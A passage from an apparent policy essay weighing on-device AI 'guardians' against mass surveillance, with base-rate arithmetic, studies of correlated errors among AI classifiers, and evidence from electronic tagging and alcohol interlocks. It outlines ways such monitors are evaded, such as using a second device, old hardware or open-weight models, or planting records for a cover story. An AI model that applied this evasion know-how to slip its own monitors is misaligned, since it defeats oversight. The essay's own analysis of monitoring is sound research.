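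Attestation proves only that approved software started. An attacker may take control afterwards by exploiting a bug. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2021 that most Android phones in use had publicly known, unpatched flaws. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from some security chips, though this takes skill and often physical access.

The proof is also useful only where somebody demands it. An AI company or a DNA supplier can refuse to serve a device that has no guardian, but nobody is in a position to demand proof from a laptop that runs its own software and needs nothing from either company. Attestation therefore suits guardians that control access to services and hazardous tools much better than guardians that cover everything a person does.

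### What device checks cannot cover

The easiest way around a guardian is to use a second device. Someone can keep a guarded phone for everyday messages and plan an attack on a borrowed laptop. To prevent this, every device would have to identify its user and apply that person's rules, which would require an identity system covering nearly all computers.

Old devices are another gap. A law that takes effect in 2028 would not put a security chip in a laptop from 2015, which can still store files and send encrypted messages. Websites could shut out old machines, but this would mostly hurt people who cannot afford new ones. Abelson and colleagues see a similar problem with phones, since people would have a reason to buy less secure ones if scanning were limited to secure devices because it is safe only there.

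The safety check also doesn't cover open-weight AI models run on private hardware, because no provider is involved to require attestation. Governments could require chip makers to build checks into new AI processors, but existing processors would be unaffected. The built-in checks would also have to distinguish a dangerous use of a model from millions of harmless ones.

Much of an attack might also happen away from computers. A guardian on a laptop might detect somebody reading about growing bacteria, but it would not see the culture in the garage or hear two people talking in a car. Bostrom's freedom tag fills this gap with cameras and microphones that the wearer carries everywhere. An individual guardian could do the same and keep its recordings private, but few people would then consider it the less intrusive option.

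### What small models can judge

Even if nobody removes a guardian, it has to recognize a harmful plan, and small models are not yet good at this. *AgentHazard* tests this ability with harmful computer tasks split into steps, most of which look innocent alone. Its researchers gave safety classifiers the first step of each task, then the first two, and so on. The classifiers had 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop and in some cases a phone.

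None of the classifiers in *AgentHazard* (2026) flagged more than 5 per cent of the tasks from the first step alone. The best one flagged 22 per cent after three steps and 27 per cent after all the steps. Three classifiers from another family flagged 15 to 17 per cent of the complete tasks, and the largest did about as well as the smallest. *AgentHazard* suggests that the low detection rates may be due to the training data rather than the size of the models. That would be encouraging for local guardians, because better training does not require a more powerful phone.

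A real plan would be harder to recognize than one in the test in one respect. The classifiers in the test received the steps in order, with nothing in between. Over a year, an attacker's steps would be scattered among thousands of emails, searches and jokes. A guardian would have to retain the relevant steps and detect that they belonged together.

*Conf-Guard* (2026), a November paper on jailbreaks that develop over several messages, notes that most classifiers judge each turn of a conversation separately. To test detectors that follow a whole conversation, it used an AI attacker that applied 13 strategies to 10 topics and labelled each of its own prompts as benign or malicious. Real plans for mass murder are so rare that nobody could easily check whether artificial ones resemble them.

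The classifiers that Anthropic tested in 2025 only had to spot dangerous knowledge in text, which is easier than judging a user's intent over months. A local guardian could also spot dangerous knowledge, and this would be useful whatever the user intended. But tests on single tasks and conversations provide little evidence of how well it could judge intent over months.

### An agent as chaperone

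An AI agent that works alongside the user could have much more context than a classifier that reads one message at a time. It could remember last month's project, open the files a request refers to and see what happened after each step. If the agent operates the computer itself, it can also stop before a dangerous step and ask what it is for.

A chaperone could reduce false alarms by asking users to explain their requests. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a way to measure how much more helpful a model becomes when users explain themselves. The model receives a question that sounds harmful but has a harmless purpose. In one condition it receives only the question, and in another the user states the purpose at once. The other two conditions are longer conversations, in which the user either clarifies the purpose along the way or challenges the model's answers without explaining anything.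 The researchers score how useful the answers are and how unsafe the worst one is. A good chaperone should become more helpful when the user gives a convincing explanation, but not when the user merely keeps pushing.

A chatbot that sees only the conversation has little evidence for telling a true explanation from a convincing lie. If someone claims to be testing a vaccine, an agent with access to the user's work could look for supporting evidence, such as years of laboratory records and a grant application. It could accept the explanation if it finds such evidence and ask for a supervisor's approval if it doesn't. This would spare many scientists the refusals they get from a cautious chatbot, without sending their records to a central reviewer.

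Such an agent would need a detailed memory of its user's life, which would be valuable to a thief or an abusive partner. It would also need more computing power than most phones have, since the most capable models run in data centres. The phone could use attestation to check a server's software, then send difficult cases to that server, which would keep its operator from reading them. The agent would still know only what the user let it see. A user could keep a harmful plan on a second laptop and fill the first with records that support a cover story.

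## False alarms and missed cases when dangerous people are rare

Suppose a detector far better than the small classifiers in *AgentHazard* judges a billion people, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, in line with Bostrom's guess of one in a million. It flags 99 per cent of the dangerous people and 0.1 per cent of the others. The arithmetic is the same for one central monitor and for a billion guardians with these error rates.

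| | Dangerous people | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is right. A flag is still very informative, since it raises the chance that a person is dangerous from one in a million to one in a thousand. But for even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

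### Judging people again and again

The 0.1 per cent has to cover the whole time the detector runs. If guardians judged their users every day and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people each day, they would flag about 31 per cent of them within a year, assuming each day's errors were independent. In practice the share would be lower because many errors would fall on the same people. A novelist who reads about poisons on Monday, for example, will probably do so again on Tuesday.

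The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned the US Senate in a letter that screening all Americans every month with 99.9 per cent accuracy could wrongly flag 3 million citizens a year. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) argues that this figure could be up to ten times too high, because it assumes that the system flags mostly new people each month.

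Collecting more data can also add false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system with 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion (a 3 followed by 34 zeros). But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 innocent people in every million. By the same formula, doubling the number of indicators without raising the threshold would flag about 83,000 in every million. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would then miss more dangerous people.

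### The dispute over data mining

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, this problem was central to an argument about data mining, which means searching large databases for patterns. The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017) describes a calculation by Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer, who counted an average of 22 jihadist terrorists a year in Western countries. If the police screened the West's 25 million Muslims with a profile that was wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would catch the 22 terrorists but also jail 250,000 innocent people.

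Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, puts the rate at about 3 new terrorists of this kind per 100 million people a year. At that rate, the detector above would catch about 30 a year among a billion people and still flag a million innocent people. He writes that most false positives are open sympathizers who never turn to violence. Pursuing them diverts investigators from real threats and leads to unfair harassment and prosecution.

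Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, add that major terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to train a predictive model on, whereas credit card companies have thousands of known frauds a year to train on. Jonas and Harper would rather have investigators follow leads from known suspects. Two of the September 11 hijackers were already suspects, and one of them was listed in the San Diego telephone directory.

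The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) also found counterterrorism far harder than commercial fraud detection. Blown to Bits (2008), a technology blog, quotes the report's conclusion that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

One of Jonas and Harper's examples is weaker evidence against data mining than they suggest. After the September 11 attacks, the owner of a data company searched his records for Muslims in circumstances he thought suspicious, and produced a list of 1,200 people that included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong, but a hit rate of one in 240 is tens of thousands of times better than picking Americans at random, and the FBI could have investigated all 1,200 people. The better objections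 are that the owner already knew what the hijackers were like, and that he selected people by religion and ethnicity.

Taipale (2007) accepts the arithmetic but calls the conclusion naive in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, his testimony to the US Senate. He argues that real systems work in stages. A broad first check selects people for a closer look, and only those who still seem suspicious move on, so an early false alarm need not do much harm. The system can also look for preparatory crimes such as identity theft, which are common enough to provide training examples. Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, makes the related argument that accurate prediction could reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring.

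Jensen and colleagues tested a staged system in a simulation of 1,000 groups of five people. They made about 2 per cent of the groups dangerous and gave everyone an imperfect suspicion score, then averaged each person's score with those of the person's contacts. The averaged scores separated dangerous people from innocent ones better at every threshold than the original scores did, because innocent people with unusually high scores mostly had low-scoring contacts, while members of a terrorist cell had contacts who also scored high. Another version remained moderately accurate while collecting complete records on only about a tenth of the population.

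This gives a central monitor an advantage, since a guardian that sees only its own user has no contacts' scores to average. But Jensen and colleagues concede that the method gives almost no advantage against people who act alone. Their simulated population also contained 20,000 times as many dangerous people as Bostrom's guess implies, so it does not show that most flags would be right when dangerous people are that rare.

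### Adding a second check

In the example of a billion people, suppose a second check with the same error rates examines everyone the first flagged. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 980 of the 990 dangerous people and about 1,000 of the million innocent ones. About half of the people still flagged are dangerous, but the two checks together miss 20 dangerous people instead of 10.

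Independence means that an innocent person who sets off the first check is no more likely than any other innocent person to set off the second. Two AI systems that read the same evidence seldom meet this condition. They learned from much the same text, so whatever makes a harmless person look dangerous to one is likely to do so to the other. Sageman's sympathizers say many of the same things as terrorists, and a second reading of their words would not show that they will never act.

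Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If both have the error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always err together), the rate of shared errors is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In one study, 15 open-weight models judged whether the same claims were true. When the researchers read the answers from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. With p at 0.1 per cent and ρ at 0.26, the formula gives about 261 shared errors per million people. About 261,000 innocent people would fail both checks, instead of 1,000, and only about one flag in 270 would be right.

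The models in that experiment made far more errors than the imagined detector, and the correlation might be lower when errors are very rare. But even a correlation of 0.01 would leave about 11,000 innocent people flagged, eleven times as many as independent checks would.

Adding more models helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated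 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to share their mistakes.

A second check is more useful if it brings new evidence. For example, a chaperone could look at a scientist's laboratory records. Taipale's stages work partly this way, because each can gather more data. But to gather this evidence, the system has to look more closely at the lives of a million people, nearly all of them innocent.

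### The chance of missing nobody

With the worst weapons, one missed attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the detector has a 99 per cent chance of catching each dangerous person, independently of the others, its chance of catching all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. To have an even chance of catching them all, it would need a sensitivity of about 99.93 per cent, and to have a 99 per cent chance, about 99.999 per cent.

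The detector is still valuable if a catastrophe might require more than one attacker. Bostrom assumes that the number required is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude. On that assumption, cutting the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10 removes two thirds of the danger.

Two checks can reduce misses if the system acts whenever either of them raises an alarm. If their errors were independent, the system would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing nobody, but it would also flag two million innocent people. If their misses instead had a correlation of 0.26, the system would miss two or three dangerous people on average, and its chance of missing nobody would fall to about 7 per cent.

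The hardest cases may be worse than this suggests. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but some attack plans might similarly escape detection by every available model. Attackers would also look for such plans on purpose, whereas nobody designed the mathematics problems to defeat every model.

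### Missing guardians and shared flaws

The example so far assumes that everyone has a guardian. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the population has none, because they own old devices or have removed it, and that half of the dangerous people are in this group. The guardians then cover 500 dangerous people and catch at most about 495, but they still flag 950,000 innocent people. Leaving 5 per cent of the population uncovered halves the number of attackers stopped and barely reduces the number of false alarms. On Bostrom's assumption, the system now removes only about 10 per cent of the danger.

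If all guardians run the same software, they can also fail together, because anyone who discovers how to fool one can fool the rest and tell others how. Guardians that had caught nearly every dangerous person for years might suddenly catch almost none. A central monitor has the same weakness, though its operator may notice the trick and can repair one system faster than a billion devices.

Using several makers limits the damage from a flawed guardian if people cannot choose which maker's device they use. With five makers and users assigned at random, a flaw in one maker's guardian would expose about 200 of the 1,000 dangerous people. If people can choose, and the flaw becomes known, all 1,000 can buy that maker's device. A system with several makers therefore needs a minimum standard that every maker must meet, and a regulator who can quickly withdraw a guardian that fails it. Even then,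 Chen's results suggest that products from different makers will share some flaws.

### What each kind of error costs

How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. A terrorism investigation of the wrong person does far more harm than a badly aimed advertisement. Jonas and Harper point out that such an advertisement wastes perhaps a dollar of the sender's money and a moment of the recipient's time, so companies accept error rates above 90 per cent.

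The table compares four responses, using invented figures for the time each false alarm takes. For the police visit, it counts two hours each for two officers and the person they visit.

| Response | Time per false alarm | Total for 1 million | Total for 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 1 minute | 2 years | 95 years |
| Blocked action, pending approval | 1 hour | 114 years | 5,700 years |
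| Police visit | 6 hours | 680 years | 34,000 years |
| Detention | 30 days | 82,000 years | 4.1 million years |

False alarms do harm beyond the time they waste. A visit from armed officers is frightening and can go badly wrong, and someone detained for a month can lose their job. Blocking urgent medical research for an hour might also do much more harm than the length of the delay suggests.

The last column shows the effect of lowering the detector's threshold. Suppose this raises its sensitivity to 99.9 per cent but its false alarm rate to 5 per cent. It now flags 50 million innocent people, and only one flag in 50,000 is correct. If the guardian only warns people, one person in twenty loses a minute. Even if only one dangerous person in a hundred gives up after a warning, innocent people lose less than ten years of combined time for each attack prevented, which would be well worth it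 if it saved one life. However, about 990 of the 1,000 attackers would remain undeterred.

If the guardian reported every flag, the same threshold would send the police to 50 million innocent people. An officer who made 900 visits a year would meet a dangerous person about once in 55 years, and might well not recognize them. The guardian would therefore need a much higher threshold, like any central monitor, and would miss more dangerous people. Making the first judgement on the device would no longer keep the harm from its mistakes small.

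At the original threshold, a million police visits would take about 2,200 full-time officers, a small share of the perhaps 3 million in a population of a billion. But a short visit can rarely establish what somebody intends. If watching one suspect around the clock took 20 officers, watching a million would take 20 million, several times the entire force.

Reviewers would have to dismiss nearly all the flags, and some of the people they dismissed would be dangerous. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, notes that when one of them turns out to be a real threat, everyone will ask why the government did not act on the earlier flag. OpenAI faced a similar question after Tumbler Ridge.

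A guardian can use a fairly low threshold for blocking if it guards only a hazardous tool and users can get mistakes corrected quickly. It needs to establish only that the step should wait for approval, not that the user is a terrorist.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". He is predicting public opinion in an extreme emergency and does not recommend the policy, but his ratio is a useful benchmark. The single detector in the example would flag about 1,010 innocent people for every plotter, which is ten times that ratio. Two independent checks would flag about one, well within the benchmark. Two checks with a correlation of 0.26 would flag about 265, and the correlation would have to fall below about 0.1 for them to meet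 it.

Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need to cause a catastrophe. This resembles putting a chaperone on a hazardous tool. A mistake would harm an innocent person much less than prison would.

Mass detention would achieve least against the most dangerous weapons. If each of the 1,000 plotters could destroy one city, jailing 990 of them along with 99,000 innocent people would save 990 cities, and many people would accept that. But if each plotter could destroy civilization, any of the ten still free could do it, and the 99,000 innocent people would be in jail for little more than a delay.

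## Evidence from electronic supervision of offenders

Courts already order some offenders to wear electronic tags instead of locking them up. A judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, got the idea from a Spider-Man comic and in 1983 sentenced the first offender to house arrest with a tag. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) reports that more than 500,000 people in the United States and Europe had worn one by 2010.

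A radio tag on the ankle signals to a box in the wearer's home, which reports if the wearer goes out during a curfew. A GPS tag records where the wearer goes. Neither tag can stop the wearer from doing anything, and the authority that receives the data may be slow to check it. About 20,900 people in England and Wales wore some kind of monitoring device in June 2024. Staff there usually view GPS data only afterwards, as Brunton-Smith (2025) notes in *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*.

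### Tags compared with prison

Many of the best studies compare tagging with prison. Judges tend to give tags to people they expect to behave, so a direct comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Researchers therefore look for similar people who were treated differently by chance.

In the province of Buenos Aires, a lottery decides which judge is on duty when the police arrest someone. Some judges often let suspects await trial at home with an electronic tag, and others never did. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared 386 tagged men, more than half of them accused of aggravated robbery, with men who had been in prison. About 13 per cent of the tagged men later went back to prison for a new crime, against 22 per cent of the others. Using only the variation that came from which judge was on duty, they estimated that tagging reduced this rate by 11 to 16 percentage points.

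French courts began using electronic tags at different times between 2000 and 2003, so whether an offender could serve a short sentence at home depended partly on where and when the case came up. Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey (2016), in *Better at Home than in Prison?*, followed 457 tagged offenders and 2,370 prisoners. Within five years, courts had reconvicted 46 per cent of the tagged offenders and 66 per cent of the prisoners. Most of this 20-point gap arose because judges had chosen lower-risk offenders for tagging. After correcting for that, the researchers attributed 6 to 7 points to the tag.

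The third study comes from Sydney, where non-violent offenders with sentences of up to 18 months could serve them at home with an electronic tag. Here too, chance decided which judge heard a case. Some judges referred about 2 per cent of eligible offenders for tagging and others about 25 per cent, according to the working paper (Williams and Weatherburn, 2019). The published version, *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (Williams and Weatherburn, 2022), estimates that tagging lowered the chance of reoffending by 22 percentage points after five years and 11 points after ten, and reduced the number of offences over the ten years by 40 per cent.

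Most of this benefit came after the tags had come off. In *Can we reduce the imprisonment rate without endangering public safety?*, Williams and Weatherburn (2025) report no difference between the two groups 6, 12 and 18 months after their sentences began, and half of the sentences lasted six months or less. They suggest that the later gains came because the tagged offenders had to work or train, attend treatment and meet their supervisors often, while the prisoners lost jobs and family ties and made criminal contacts. Henneguelle and colleagues similarly found larger benefits among people who had to work and whose supervisors visited them at home.

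An AI guardian would not produce these gains, because the people it supervised would otherwise be free, not in prison. The early result from Sydney is more relevant, because the tagged offenders had more opportunity to commit crimes than the prisoners but apparently did not commit more. However, the tagged offenders were non-violent, officials had assessed them as suitable, and they knew that a new offence would probably send them to prison for the rest of their sentence.

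*A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders* (Belur, Thornton and colleagues, 2020) found 34 studies of tagging and combined the results of 18. The overall effect was favourable, but statistically significant only in studies that measured how long people took to reoffend, not in those that counted how many did. Tagging clearly did better than prison and also reduced reoffending among sex offenders. For people leaving prison, who would otherwise have had ordinary supervision or none, the effect could have been due to chance. Only two of the 18 studies assigned people to tagging at random.

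### Tags compared with no tag

The most relevant studies for guardians compare people with a device to similar people without one. Some of the largest come from England and Wales.

In April 2021, the Ministry of Justice began putting compulsory GPS tags on burglars, thieves and robbers leaving prison in six police areas, and extended the scheme to 19 areas that September. People wore the tags for up to a year. *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025) compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 similar men released in other areas. Brunton-Smith studied an older scheme, in which courts used radio tags to enforce curfews for offenders who stayed out of prison. He matched about 16,000 tagged offenders to a similar number without tags. A second analysis of that scheme, summarized in ADR UK's *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency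 Electronic Monitoring*, used a different outcome measure, new convictions.

| Study | Group | Outcome within 12 months | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair and McAlonan | Men leaving prison after theft, burglary or robbery | Reoffended | 26% | 33% |
| Brunton-Smith | Offenders on community orders | Reoffended | 40% | 51% |
| Brunton-Smith | Offenders with suspended prison sentences | Reoffended | 32% | 40% |
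| ADR UK | Offenders with suspended prison sentences | Reconvicted | 30% | 33% |

ADR UK reports no clear reduction in reconvictions for community orders, where Brunton-Smith found the largest effect, so the effect of the tagged curfews is uncertain. Matching can also miss differences between the groups. For example, a tagged curfew requires a stable address, and people who have one may be less likely to reoffend anyway. Part of the effect may also come from staying at home at night rather than from the tag.

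In Brunton-Smith's study, the difference in new offences was concentrated in the first few months, when people were still wearing the tags. This is the opposite of the pattern in Sydney, and what one would expect if tags hindered crime without changing the people who wore them. Sinclair and McAlonan reach a similar conclusion about the GPS tags, which had no detectable effect on whether people kept appointments or obeyed the other conditions of their release.

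An American study, *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022), is less encouraging. It used the near-random assignment of judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, to compare tagging before trial with both jail and release. Compared with release, tagging reduced minor crimes and missed court dates, but led to more new cases for breaking bail conditions. Rivera concludes that tagging is probably an adequate substitute for jail, but may not prevent enough serious crime to justify tagging people whom a judge would otherwise release.

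### Deterred, caught or cleared

The English GPS scheme automatically searched for suspects. When the police reported a burglary, for instance, software checked whether anyone with a tag had been within 100 metres at about the time it happened. By the end of 2024 the police had submitted about 1.2 million crimes. The searches produced 31,963 alerts, which led to 237 charges or summonses and 163 convictions. Sinclair and McAlonan write that under 1 per cent of searches produced an alert, but the rate calculated from their counts is 2.7 per cent. Some police forces also credited the scheme with prosecutions of people who weren't in it.

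The convictions were less than 1 per cent of all convictions for the same crimes in those areas. If the tags prevented about 1,200 offences, as Sinclair and McAlonan estimate, it was probably mostly because the wearers expected the police to find out and were deterred. Similar devices would therefore probably be less effective against the apocalyptic residual, whom the threat of punishment would not deter.

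The tags may have been more useful for clearing people. Police officers said the location data let them rule out suspects early, and Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that it prevented about 16,000 arrests in three years. That figure looks too high. The scheme fitted about 3,360 tags to the group they studied, so each tag would have had to prevent nearly five arrests, even though half the wearers were enrolled for less than six months. The estimate also assumes that arrests in the two sets of police areas would otherwise have followed the same trend, but their trends had differed slightly in earlier years. The principle is still attractive, because a guardian with a reliable record could help an innocent scientist answer a false alarm, if the scientist controlled who saw the record.

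### Devices that block the act

An alcohol interlock is a better model for a guardian that prevents an act. The driver has to blow into it before starting the car and again at intervals on the road. The repeated tests make it harder to cheat by asking a sober friend to blow.

In 2011, Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of interlocks, most of which compared convicted drink-drivers who had the device with others who had lost their licences. While the interlocks were installed, users were rearrested for drink-driving less often, by a median of 67 per cent. The difference disappeared after the interlocks were removed. A randomized trial of 1,387 repeat offenders in Maryland, published in 1999, found that alcohol-related traffic violations fell by about 65 per cent during the year with the interlock.

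This effect is much larger than that of the English tags, even though most of the comparison group had lost the right to drive. The interlock's task is easy because it involves measuring one chemical and controlling the machine needed for the crime, without determining why the driver wants to go out. But drivers can easily avoid it by borrowing another car, and Elder and colleagues warn that few eligible offenders take part. Many prefer to lose their licence, which is a small version of the opt-out dilemma.

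South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme, which began in 2005, restricts offenders' drinking instead of their use of a car. Participants, many of them repeat drink-drivers, take a breath test twice a day or wear a bracelet that detects alcohol in their sweat. Anyone who fails a test goes straight to jail, usually for a night or two. Kilmer and colleagues reported in 2013 that participants passed more than 99 per cent of their breath tests. After counties adopted the programme, arrests for repeat drink-driving fell by 12 per cent and arrests for domestic violence by 9 per cent. A later study of individual participants found that the programme roughly halved their chance of a new arrest or a revoked probation within a year.

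The breath test cannot physically stop anyone from drinking, so the programme depends on participants knowing that they will be tested within hours and that failing brings an immediate, modest penalty. The interlock would stop even a drunk driver who had forgotten about the penalty or did not care. To stop people who are indifferent to punishment, a guardian would have to work like the interlock.

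### AI supervision

Newer systems try to interpret what people say or write, which breath tests and tags do not have to do. The UK government plans to use AI to assess how dangerous offenders are and to put the most dangerous under tighter supervision. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice also announced a pilot of remote check-ins in four probation regions. Offenders record short videos on their phones and answer questions about what they have been doing. Software checks that the right person is answering, and a failed match or a worrying answer alerts the probation service.

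Face matching can confirm who is answering, but not whether the answers are true. The check-ins could still help probation officers by finding people who are struggling and willing to say so. To test whether the check-ins also catch people who are hiding something, the ministry would have to compare people's answers with their later arrests, and include people who never triggered an alert. A count of alerts alone would have the same flaw as OpenAI's count of referrals.

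Courts in Britain and the United States can also order people convicted of online sexual offences to install monitoring software on their computers. The software may record the sites they visit, take screenshots or flag particular words, and it sends reports to an officer. It is the closest of the devices in this section to an AI guardian on a laptop. Most public evidence on how well it works comes from individual cases.

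*Wired* magazine reported one of these cases in 2023. A man in Indiana was awaiting trial for possessing child abuse images, and his family had to install an app called Covenant Eyes on their devices. The app reported that his wife's phone had visited a pornography site, and the court sent him back to jail. She said nobody had opened the site, and the magazine found that a phone could contact a site in the background and make the app record a visit. The app had detected a real connection, but people drew the wrong conclusion about who had caused it. A more capable AI might have noticed the ambiguity and, if designed to do so, reported its doubts along with the alarm.

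### What goes wrong

In March 2013, a man on parole in Colorado removed his tag, which sent an alert as designed. Officials took about five days to conclude that he had fled. During that time he killed a pizza delivery driver and then Tom Clements, the head of the state's prison system.

An alert like this is easy to miss among many others. Later that year, the Associated Press asked American agencies how many alarms they received, and 21 of them reported 256,408 in one month from 26,343 offenders, or about ten per person. A tag stops transmitting if its battery runs out, and it can lose its signal inside a large building. Officers therefore get used to harmless alarms, and may at first assume that an offender who has run away forgot to charge the tag.

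Monitoring takes a lot of staff time even when nothing is wrong. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that probation staff spent 140,000 hours on the English GPS scheme in three years, including 110,000 on regular reviews of location data. That is about 42 hours for each tag fitted and 117 hours for each offence prevented. Supervising a billion people at 42 hours each would take about 23 million full-time staff for a year. AI could do most of the reviewing, but people would still have to respond to the alarms it passed on.

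Some wearers deliberately tamper with their tags or break them. Sinclair and McAlonan could identify about 2,400 incidents of tampering with tags or with the boxes in people's homes. In Buenos Aires, 66 of the 386 tagged men, or 17 per cent, broke their bracelets and fled, while nobody in the sample escaped from prison. Men who had been in prison before were more likely to flee, but those accused of the most serious crimes were not. Reserving tags for people accused of minor offences would therefore not have prevented the escapes.

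Contractors make mistakes as well. In England in 2011, staff of the security company G4S fitted a tag to a man's artificial leg, which he could take off when he wanted to go out. Two years later, the government found that G4S and another contractor, Serco, had charged it for tagging people who were in prison, had left the country or had died. After Serco took over the tagging contract in 2024, delays left some people without a tag for weeks after their release. In each case, official records listed people as supervised when they were not. A government that required guardians on every computer would need its own way of checking that the guardians were in place, such as remote attestation, rather than relying on the supplier's figures.

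### Returning to prison for breaking the rules

A supervision device can also create new ways to break the conditions of release without harming anyone, such as missing a curfew or letting the battery run down. California Policy Lab's *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco* found that most people tagged before trial there failed to complete the programme, often within the first two weeks. Of those who broke the rules, 60 per cent were back in custody within a week of leaving the programme.

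Nearly 80 per cent of people without stable housing failed, compared with about half of those who had it. One likely reason is that a tag needs regular charging, which is difficult for someone sleeping on the street. A rule that is easy for most people to follow can be nearly impossible for some. A compulsory guardian that required a charged phone and a good internet connection would create the same problem.

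This outcome is not inevitable. In the English GPS scheme, about 62 per cent of both the tagged and the untagged men went back to prison within a year for breaking the conditions of their release or committing another offence, so the tags did not increase an already very high rate. In the United States, Williams and Weatherburn note, one in eight people in state prisons is there for a technical violation of probation, whether or not they wore a device. Much therefore depends on how officials respond to minor breaches. South Dakota's penalty of a night or two in jail is unpleasant, but people can serve it without losing their jobs.

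### Extending the interlock to every driver

Congress's order to put impaired-driving detection in all new cars would extend the principle of the interlock from convicted drivers to everyone. The law allows a car either to measure the driver's blood alcohol or to infer impairment from how the person drives. The second approach is closer to what an AI guardian does and has a similar weakness, since a tired or ill person may drive much like a drunk one.

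Very few journeys involve a drunk driver, so the false alarm rate would have to be tiny. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that adults drove after drinking too much 127 million times in 2020, or about 350,000 times a day. Suppose Americans make 500 million car journeys a day and every car has a sensor that detects 90 per cent of drunk drivers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sober ones. Each day, the sensors would stop about 315,000 drunk drivers and 500,000 sober ones.

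A sober driver stranded by a false alarm may miss a shift or be unable to flee a wildfire or a violent partner. Half a million false alarms a day would probably turn the public against the technology, even though drunk driving kills around 12,000 Americans a year. With a false alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, the sensors would stop only 5,000 sober drivers a day. That rate is difficult to reach because many people drive after one or two drinks, so a small measurement error can put them on the wrong side of the legal limit.

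More mistakes are tolerable in an interlock for convicted drivers, because there are far fewer of these drivers, they are much more likely to be drunk, and they have usually had to accept the inconvenience in order to drive. This helps explain why courts have used interlocks for decades while the universal version has stalled. In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to defund the new rule, so the mandate survives, but the rule is still unfinished.

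### From offenders to unknown attackers

The people in these studies were already known to the police, and many were likely to offend again. In the English GPS study, a third of the untagged men did so within a year. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is a potential mass murderer, which would make such people more than 300,000 times rarer in the general population than reoffenders were among the untagged men. Programmes for offenders can also choose whom they supervise, which makes even a fairly crude device such as a tag worthwhile. A universal guardian would lose this advantage because it would have to cover everyone.

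A court also enforced the use of every compulsory device. It could order someone to wear a tag, hear their side after an alarm and send them to jail if they removed it. Somebody who has never been convicted has no such duty to obey, and making it an offence to remove a guardian would turn a safety measure into something like a sentence. Without the threat of jail, the results from South Dakota and Sydney would probably not carry over to guardians.

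The interlock's success at blocking should carry over better, because it does not depend on knowing users' intentions or frightening them. This success supports putting guardians on DNA synthesizers and other hazardous tools that an attacker cannot easily replace. There is no reason to expect such a guardian to reform users, and the fact that drivers return to drunk driving after the interlock is removed suggests that the guardian must stay in place for as long as the tool is dangerous.

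Even the best of these results would be too weak against the worst weapons. If guardians reduced the number of successful attackers by 67 per cent, as interlocks reduced rearrests, they would remove about 12 per cent of the danger from 8,000 would-be attackers under Bostrom's assumptions. If guardians stopped everyone who kept them on, but 17 per cent of attackers escaped, the same share as among the tagged men in Buenos Aires, about 80 per cent of the danger would remain.

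Di Tella and Schargrodsky calculate that tagging suspects in Buenos Aires instead of imprisoning them produced a net benefit of $18,460 per person, mostly from lower prison costs. They subtracted $5,436 for crimes by people who escaped, valuing the average crime at $340. In 2008, a man who had escaped from electronic monitoring killed a family of four, including two children, and the province later suspended the programme. More than 910 people had worn the tags by then, so the total benefit was about $17 million. Whether this outweighed the four deaths is debatable, since prison also makes some people more dangerous after their release. If one escape could lead to a pandemic, the savings from tagging everyone else would be negligible by comparison.

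## Evidence from parental controls and school monitoring

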